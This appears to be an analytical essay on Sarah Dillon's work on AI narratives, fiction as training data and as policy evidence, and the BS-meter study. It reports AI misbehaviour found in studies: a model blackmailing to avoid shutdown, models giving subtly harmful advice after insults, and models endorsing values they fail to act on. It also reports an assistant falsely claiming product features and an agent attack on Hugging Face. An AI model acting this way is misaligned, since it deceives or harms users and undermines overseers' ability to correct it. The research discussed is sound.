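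Anthropic had better results with fiction. In a 2025 safety test, its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company attributed this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. Its researchers used a model to write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, the researchers said in passages quoted by IFLScience. Anthropic reported that the stories improved behaviour even though they were very unlike its tests.

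This is good evidence that fiction can help train a model. It is weaker evidence that the model learned blackmail from science fiction, as Anthropic's researchers said it "most likely" did, because good stories could correct a fault that came from somewhere else.

Stories without any machines in them can also affect how a model behaves. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

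In another experiment, the researchers conveyed a character's feelings only through the narration. For instance, a helper's fingers pause over the keyboard when someone mentions a spreadsheet, though she still gives good advice. A model trained on such stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. A literary critic would call this reading for subtext. The result suggests that a list of what characters say and do would leave out some of what a model learns from fiction.

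The model also picked up habits more readily from helpful, polite characters than from dismissive ones, and more readily from characters with ties to Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters linked to less prestigious universities. This bears on Dillon's question about whose stories inform AI. If the pattern holds for ordinary training, adding stories about a wider range of people may not be enough, because the model could still learn more from characters who already resemble its concept of an assistant. However, the stories were artificial and had little plot, and the model was trained on them in concentrated form after its main training. A novel among billions of web pages may have much less effect.

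Later training can also undo what a model has learned from descriptions. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs. They trained a model on documents about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the charter and saving money later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour saving money, and the figure fell to 13%, though this model still endorsed the charter in conversation. A company that trained its AI on admirable stories and then rewarded it for something else could similarly end up with an AI that endorses the stories' values but often fails to act on them.

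### Using science fiction to write rules

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) came closer to using novels to teach morality, though they put the lessons in a model's instructions rather than its training text. They asked a language model to recall moments in 824 works, mostly science fiction but including some science books, when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model then used these moments to produce 9,056 questions with alternative answers, and rules that would prevent the bad decisions.

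People judged the answers to a small subset of 51 questions. The fictional machines' decisions agreed with human judgement 21.2% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a current model and 95.8% for the same model with a set of the rules in its instructions. So a model that can recall hundreds of these plots does not simply copy their villains. But the comparison favours the model, because writers make robots decide badly to create a plot, while the model only had to recognise a good answer.

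Sermanet and colleagues worked from the model's memory of the stories rather than the originals. The model wrongly gave saving the planet as Skynet's motive for launching nuclear missiles in *The Terminator*, for example. They argued that this did not matter for a test of ethics, which is fair, but the study therefore shows little about what a close reading of the stories could teach. Some of the rules were also doubtful, such as one based on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* that lets a robot start violence against humans in immediate self-defence.

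### Diverse stories and favourable ones

None of these experiments tested what Dillon proposed. She asked for a wider range of stories and storytellers, whereas the researchers mostly varied how well the characters behaved. Tice and colleagues used a few language models to write millions of documents about well-behaved AIs, which made the portrayal favourable without adding any new human authors. A more diverse group of authors might well write more stories of rebellion, particularly if Dihal is right that such stories are really about exploited people.

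Dillon's own examples were about prejudice. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled a picture of a Black woman as a gorilla, and in 2016 a Microsoft chatbot posted racist and sexist messages. Better novels would not have helped the photo app, because it learned from pictures. Her suggestion is reasonable for language models but untested. Researchers could test it by varying who wrote the stories and where, while keeping the share of good and bad AIs in them the same, and then measuring whether the model's answers contained fewer stereotypes.

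### The BS-meter

Dillon has also studied the text that language models produce. *The BS-meter* (Trevisan, Giddens et al., 2024), which she co-wrote, examines whether ChatGPT's style has anything in common with political and corporate language. "BS" stands for "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. According to Dillon's list of publications, the journal *AI & Society* was due to publish the final version in August 2026.

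The researchers collected 1,000 articles from the scientific journal *Nature*. They gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, the titles of real *Nature* articles and asked it to write articles to match. ChatGPT had no access to the findings, so it made up data and filled the gaps with vague scientific prose. The researchers trained two programs to distinguish the real articles from the imitations, one using how often particular words appeared and the other using the contexts in which they appeared. Both did so without error. The researchers combined the programs' confidence levels into a score from 0, most like *Nature*, to 100, most like ChatGPT.

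They applied this meter to texts unrelated to either. Forty-five British party manifestos from 1945 to 2005 averaged 49.36, and 45 transcripts of everyday speech averaged 9.40. In a second test they used the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them think are pointless. Fifty texts associated with such jobs, including mission statements and chief executives' biographies, averaged 52.47. Fifty comparison texts, including repair instructions and biographies of engineers, averaged 28.87.

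The differences are large, but their meaning is uncertain. The manifestos' average score of 49.36 is almost exactly halfway between *Nature* and ChatGPT, although Trevisan and colleagues wrote that politicians "talk like ChatGPT". The low score for everyday speech is also odd, because a chat between friends has little in common with a physics paper. The meter may be measuring little more than whether a text sounds unlike ChatGPT.

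Another problem with the second test is that the researchers chose the texts themselves and the two groups differ in genre. A mission statement would probably sound different from repair instructions even if writing it were a useful job. Trevisan and colleagues acknowledged that they had found a pattern of language but had not established what it reflects.

They also did not measure indifference to truth. Every ChatGPT article in their training set was made up, so the meter cannot separate machine writing from fabrication, and an accurate article by ChatGPT might score just as high. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure indifference directly by comparing the probability a model assigns to a statement with whether the model asserts it. They also tested a small model as a shopping assistant. In 20.9% of cases where the model had no information about a feature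 the customer wanted, its output said the product had that feature. After training aimed at satisfying users, the rate rose to 84.5%.

That result supports part of Dillon and her co-authors' explanation. They blamed ChatGPT's manner less on the underlying language model than on what its developers add to turn it into a chatbot, including training on human ratings. They compared these additions to a book's title, cover and blurb, which influence how people read the text.

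The BS-meter scores a text by its similarity to what GPT-4o wrote when it had to invent its findings. A newer model may write differently, and one that can search for sources could report a recent discovery accurately. To draw conclusions about such a model, researchers would need to collect new samples and retrain the meter, preferably on both true and false articles by the same model so that they could separate its style from its disregard for the facts.

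## Using fiction as evidence in decisions about AI

Dillon also thinks that governments can learn from stories about AI, whatever effect those stories have on the public, engineers or language models. She worked out how with Claire Craig, a geophysicist who once directed the UK Government Office for Science. Their 2021 book, *Storylistening: Narrative Evidence and Public Reasoning*, is named after their word for gathering evidence from stories to inform decisions. They have given several shorter pieces the same title. One of these, an article on climate change, defines narrative evidence as what experts produce when they engage critically with stories and with other people's engagement with stories (Dillon and Craig, 2022).

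In *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence*, Dillon, Craig and Tasker (2026) distinguished storytelling, which aims to persuade, from storylistening, which aims to inform. A health department is storytelling when it makes a moving film about vaccination, and storylistening when it asks scholars which stories people already tell about vaccines and what assumptions those stories contain.

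Scholars would read widely and give officials a synthesis, so officials would not have to read the novels themselves. At a talk in Oxford, Craig and Dillon (2022) said they had no wish to make the prime minister read Jane Austen before a committee meeting. A single story is not enough, and a story need not be good to be useful. Dillon described "Deadline", a short story that anticipated the Manhattan Project before it became public, as awful in many ways but very interesting for what it got right.

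The book also sets aside the popular idea that fiction improves people by teaching them empathy. Dillon's early paper *The Function of Stories* included empathy and persuasion among six functions of stories, but it noted that a much publicised 2013 experiment, which seemed to show that literary fiction makes readers better at understanding other minds, had failed to replicate. Dillon found more support for persuasion. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that the more absorbed readers were in a story, the more closely their beliefs matched it, whether or not it was labelled as fiction. This is a good reason for ministers to be wary of gripping films when making decisions about AI.

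### The four functions

Dillon and Craig identified four functions of stories, all of which concern what groups can learn from them. The first is to offer new points of view on a problem. In a 2021 blog post on *Storylistening*, they gave the example of stories about alien minds, which show how many things "intelligence" might mean. Some of these stories feature intelligence spread across a whole system, which Craig and Dillon considered more relevant to AI policy than humanoid robots. They recommended Ursula Le Guin's "Vaster than Empires and More Slow", which also connects AI with climate change, two subjects that usually have separate experts.

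Stories also help to form collective identities. Shared reading, for example, helped to form a community among the AI researchers Dillon interviewed. In *Storylistening*, where they answer questions from the book's launch, Dillon and Craig (2022) point out that mapping who shares even a false story can show which groups matter to a policy, whatever the story's content.

Third, stories can serve as narrative models. Austen's novels give a modern reader some of the rules of middle-class social life in her time but, like any model, they leave things out, including war and colonialism. At Oxford, Craig gave a hypothetical example of how this might work for AI. So many sectors use AI that it is hard even to picture how to govern it. Scholars could collect stories about distributed decision-making and its effects on jobs, both from science fiction and from people whose jobs are at risk. These stories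 might suggest new ways of organising labour or new kinds of company, and officials could use them to decide what to ask about AI in welfare or policing. Craig did not name a story or say what officials would learn from it.

Finally, stories can help people anticipate the future. Craig and Dillon said that Don DeLillo and other novelists of the 1990s had anticipated the financial fragility that became obvious a decade later. This is the least convincing of the four functions, because it is easy to find the right novel after the crash. Other novels of the 1990s anticipated things that never happened, and an official reading them in 1999 could not have known which to believe. Scholars could test the claim by writing down now what a set of novels suggests about AI and checking it in ten years.

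Whatever function a story serves, Dillon and Craig want experts to look for what they call narrative deficits, the stories that people are not telling or hearing. Famous stories draw attention away from others. Dillon and Craig also want everyone else to acquire some "narrative literacy". When a newspaper prints a picture of the Terminator beside an article on AI, a literate reader would ask what function the picture serves, rather than dismiss it as fiction or assume that it must be misleading the public.

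### Whether a story can count as evidence

The argument for storylistening is roughly that stories contain knowledge as well as feeling, that trained readers can reliably extract this knowledge, and that decision-makers lack it and should therefore consider it alongside scientific and economic evidence.

Dillon and Craig defend the first step by comparing stories with scientific models. In "Storylistening", a commentary for the *Journal of the British Academy*, they argued that a scientific model is itself a kind of fiction, since it represents the world only indirectly (Dillon and Craig, 2022). This shows that a story can be useful without being literally true. But scientists trust a climate model because they have compared its results with measured temperatures, not merely because it simplifies. Historians can check Austen's novels against letters and wills, whereas no such records exist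 yet for a novel about life with AI in 2060.

One of Dillon and Craig's two answers is a test of whether a story's particular details generalize to the point that matters for policy, which they call metonymic legitimacy. Readers might learn something about care homes in general from a novel about one family's robot nurse, or only about that family. This is the right question, but Dillon and Craig did not set out steps for answering it, and two sensible readers could disagree.

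Dillon and Craig's other answer is to use stories only alongside other kinds of evidence, which can expose a bad one. They conceded at the book's launch that some stories give a wrong account of causes, and that other evidence cannot assess some accounts at all. Many stories about future AI cannot be assessed this way. A story can still alert officials to a possibility they had missed, but they cannot use it to judge how likely that possibility is. Dillon and Craig also said that fiction can be valuable because it prompts good questions, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it supplies knowledge.

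An official who uses a reading of fiction as evidence needs a way to tell whether it is a good one. Dillon and Craig list safeguards they consider similar to those in science, including thorough literature reviews, close attention to the text, peer review and knowledge that accumulates over time. These would catch a scholar who got the plot wrong or ignored earlier criticism, but two scholars given the same novels and the same policy question might still give different advice. Dillon's own reading of Weizenbaum's DOCTOR as male is open to dispute, even though the text is short and well known.

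Politics makes agreement harder. After running two trial projects, Tasker, Dillon and Craig (2025) reported in *How to Do Evidence Synthesis* that scholars struggled to keep their own politics out of a synthesis. They doubted that a literary scholar could easily treat Edward Bellamy's socialist utopia *Looking Backward* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, a favourite of American libertarians, equally. They advised scholars either to admit that they were using one approach or to cover several as impartially as they could. This advice is sensible, but it would be more reassuring if two teams had separately studied the same question and reached similar conclusions.

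For the third step, Dillon and Craig reviewed the 269 chapter authors of a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, counting some people more than once, and found that none came from the humanities. This doesn't show that the report was worse without humanities scholars. Officials already know plenty of stories about AI, but they are less likely to know the obscure ones, where an expert has a clear advantage. Dillon's example at Oxford was *Conceiving Ada*, an experimental film by Lynn Hershman Leeson that few officials would come across on their own.

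### A game about pilotless aircraft

In *Futures of autonomous flight* (2021), Olivia Belton and Dillon instead had members of the public make up the stories. Volunteers in three focus groups played a collaborative storytelling game, producing stories set in futures where autonomous aircraft were common. Belton and Dillon then analysed these stories for "anticipatory assumptions", the beliefs about the future that people bring to a new technology.

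The players made assumptions about technical failure, whether businesses and governments could be trusted, and the climate crisis. Belton and Dillon concluded that people without expertise judge a new technology by the politics and culture of their own time. Some of the players' concerns had little to do with the aircraft. An engineer who asked only whether passengers would trust a computer to land might never have learned of their concerns about the climate, so the game was useful for finding out what to ask.

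This kind of evidence is also easier to check than a novel about the future, because it concerns what people think now. A researcher could ask a large random sample about the same concerns to find out how common they are. Three groups of volunteers cannot show that, so Belton and Dillon went too far when they wrote that these assumptions determine public perception of autonomous flight. Since all three groups played the game, it is also unclear whether an ordinary discussion would have produced the same worries. The paper appeared after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in 2018 and 2019, when an automated system repeatedly pushed their noses down, so people would probably have thought of technical failure and untrustworthy companies without the game.

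Boeing also paid for the research, as Belton and Dillon disclosed. The findings do not flatter the industry, so there is no obvious sign the money affected them. But Belton and Dillon added that anyone who wished to communicate the possible benefits of autonomous flight still had work to do. A company could use what it learned from the game to build a product people would trust, or to write better advertisements for one they do not. Research done for storylistening can therefore be used for storytelling, and the researchers have little control over how a sponsor uses it.

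### Walton's objection

The strongest criticism concerns the stories themselves. Jo Lindsay Walton, who also writes science fiction, argued in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) that recent science fiction is "a generally poor space" for thinking about the politics and ethics of AI.

Most AI in use today comes from machine learning, in which developers adjust a system to data instead of writing its rules by hand. According to Walton, science fiction writers have largely ignored this and kept asking twentieth-century questions: whether a machine can feel, whether a person can love one, and whether machines will rebel or become gods. But AI affects people in ways that have no good human equivalent. It makes surveillance easier, uses a great deal of energy and helps institutions make unfair decisions that nobody can explain. A story that presents such harms as an uprising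 of machines makes it hard to see who is being hurt and by whom.

Stories that borrow ideas from machine learning can worsen misunderstandings of it. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a scientist wants to open up the robot Klara because her mind is a black box, a term for systems whose decisions even experts struggle to explain. But Klara, who narrates the novel, explains herself very well, and is mysterious in the way that a person is. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL", a language model holds the complete text of everything it has read. Real models generally do not, although many people believe they do. Science fiction is supposed to make readers see the world afresh by changing something about it, but a change that matches a common mistake confirms that mistake instead.

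Walton compares the genre to a charming, semi-retired expert who has not kept up with the field and corrects people who have. The expert still knows a lot about the past, including hopes that others have forgotten, but is a dangerous source on the present. Walton allows for exceptions, such as Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" and the work of several Chinese writers, but thinks they succeed in spite of the genre. In a 2023 blog post, Walton made a similar criticism of scholars, writing that Dillon's co-edited *AI Narratives* "barely mentions Machine Learning", apart from two chapters or so.

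Walton also conceded that the criticism might be unfair to stories that are really about racism or labour, or that are just for fun, and added that things could change quickly after ChatGPT. Some of the old plots have since become more relevant, as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed, though the agents did not need feelings to carry it out.

Dillon took a much more favourable view in 2018, when she told the University of Cambridge that people should treat science fiction as "an important dataset" and that it had already explored all the questions people were raising about AI. Walton's list of neglected harms is good evidence against the second remark. The first has a problem too, because a dataset is useful only to someone who knows how it was collected. Popular stories imitate each other, so a hundred novels about robot revolts are not a hundred independent forecasts,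 and reading more of them would not correct a bias they share.

Storylistening is a better answer than the dataset remark, because it requires experts to notice what popular stories leave out. Walton's essay is close to an example of the method. Walton read dozens of stories, identified the questions that dominate them and found a gap where machine learning should be, which Dillon and Craig would call a narrative deficit. The two sides are also close in practice. Vector (2023), the British Science Fiction Association journal that Walton helps edit, published an article by Dillon and Craig on why science fiction matters for public reasoning.

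An expert reader could also make good use of the exceptions. In Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice", which Walton mentions, the main character keeps uploading pictures of petty crime so that the police will devote more resources to the area. Even if nothing in the story ever happened, an official who plans to send out patrols by algorithm could use it to form a practical question: will residents change what they report once they know how the system works? The official could then answer that question with police data.

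However, a literary scholar may not notice that the language model in Hewitt's story is unrealistic. Someone who understands the technology has to read the stories too, or at least check the synthesis. Dillon and Craig insist on mixed evidence, which allows for this but does not guarantee it. *AI Narratives* suggests that literary scholars can write at length about AI while saying little about how it works. Storylistening answers Walton's charge only if technical experts take part from the start, when the group is still choosing which stories to read.

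### Nuclear and space policy

Dillon and Craig have since made storylistening part of a broader campaign for what they call plural, innovative and novel evidence, or PINE. *The Case for PINE* recommends choosing evidence according to what a policy needs, instead of automatically consulting economists about finance and geologists about volcanoes. That principle is hard to object to, but the two trial projects that Dillon and Craig ran with Alex Tasker of the University of Bristol are better evidence of whether it works.

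For the nuclear project, the team interviewed seven practitioners about what they wanted to know. An advisory board then commissioned ten papers of at most 1,500 words, each summarising what one area of literature could offer. Researchers and practitioners discussed the papers at a workshop. According to Craig, in *Plural, Innovative and Novel Evidence (PINE) in Debate and Action*, the work raised questions about the stories that a fairly closed community of nuclear experts still relied on. For example, the experts treated nuclear weapons as separate from risks such as climate change, and passed on their practices through fixed accounts of single events like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

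The space project was larger, with seven papers of 7,000 to 8,000 words on subjects such as what science fiction can contribute to policy on terraforming (making other planets habitable). Its steering group included people from the European Space Agency and the Government Office for Science, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Future uses of space* (2025). Craig reported that stories about the future suggested giving networks of shared sovereignty more attention than national policy currently does. In the stories, small, distant communities also quickly formed their own rules, as citizens of warring nations may do when they share a space station.

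These are reasonable things for a space strategist to think about, but strategists may not have needed fiction to find them. Historians of colonies and polar bases could have made the point about distant communities with real examples. The advisory board checked the nuclear papers and report, but no outside scholars reviewed them, which Tasker and colleagues attribute to a lack of time and money.

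There is no known case of a government decision changing because of storylistening. Tasker and colleagues singled out a different effect, a long discussion of networked governance in space. *Reading the Stars* (2024), the space project's report, expresses the hope that each reader will have a moment of "easy surprise or of changed recognition". Craig wrote that an urgent next step was to learn how officials and academics can fully engage with findings that disturb their assumptions. Officials often ignore scientific advice too, so the lack of a changed decision does not prove that the narrative evidence was poor. A fairer test would give two groups of officials the same problem, give only one group the narrative evidence, and have independent judges compare their options.

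Neither project was about AI. Dillon is now supervising a doctoral project that uses AI narratives to study AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act as people intend and in line with acceptable values.

Dillon and Craig's clearest example of fiction affecting a decision-maker comes from outside their own work. They report that the 2011 film *Contagion* helped Matt Hancock, the UK health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, to recognise the importance of an early vaccine strategy. They take this as a sign that governments need a more rigorous way of using stories. But this was not storylistening by their own definition, because Hancock had watched a single film and had no panel of scholars or synthesis to draw on.
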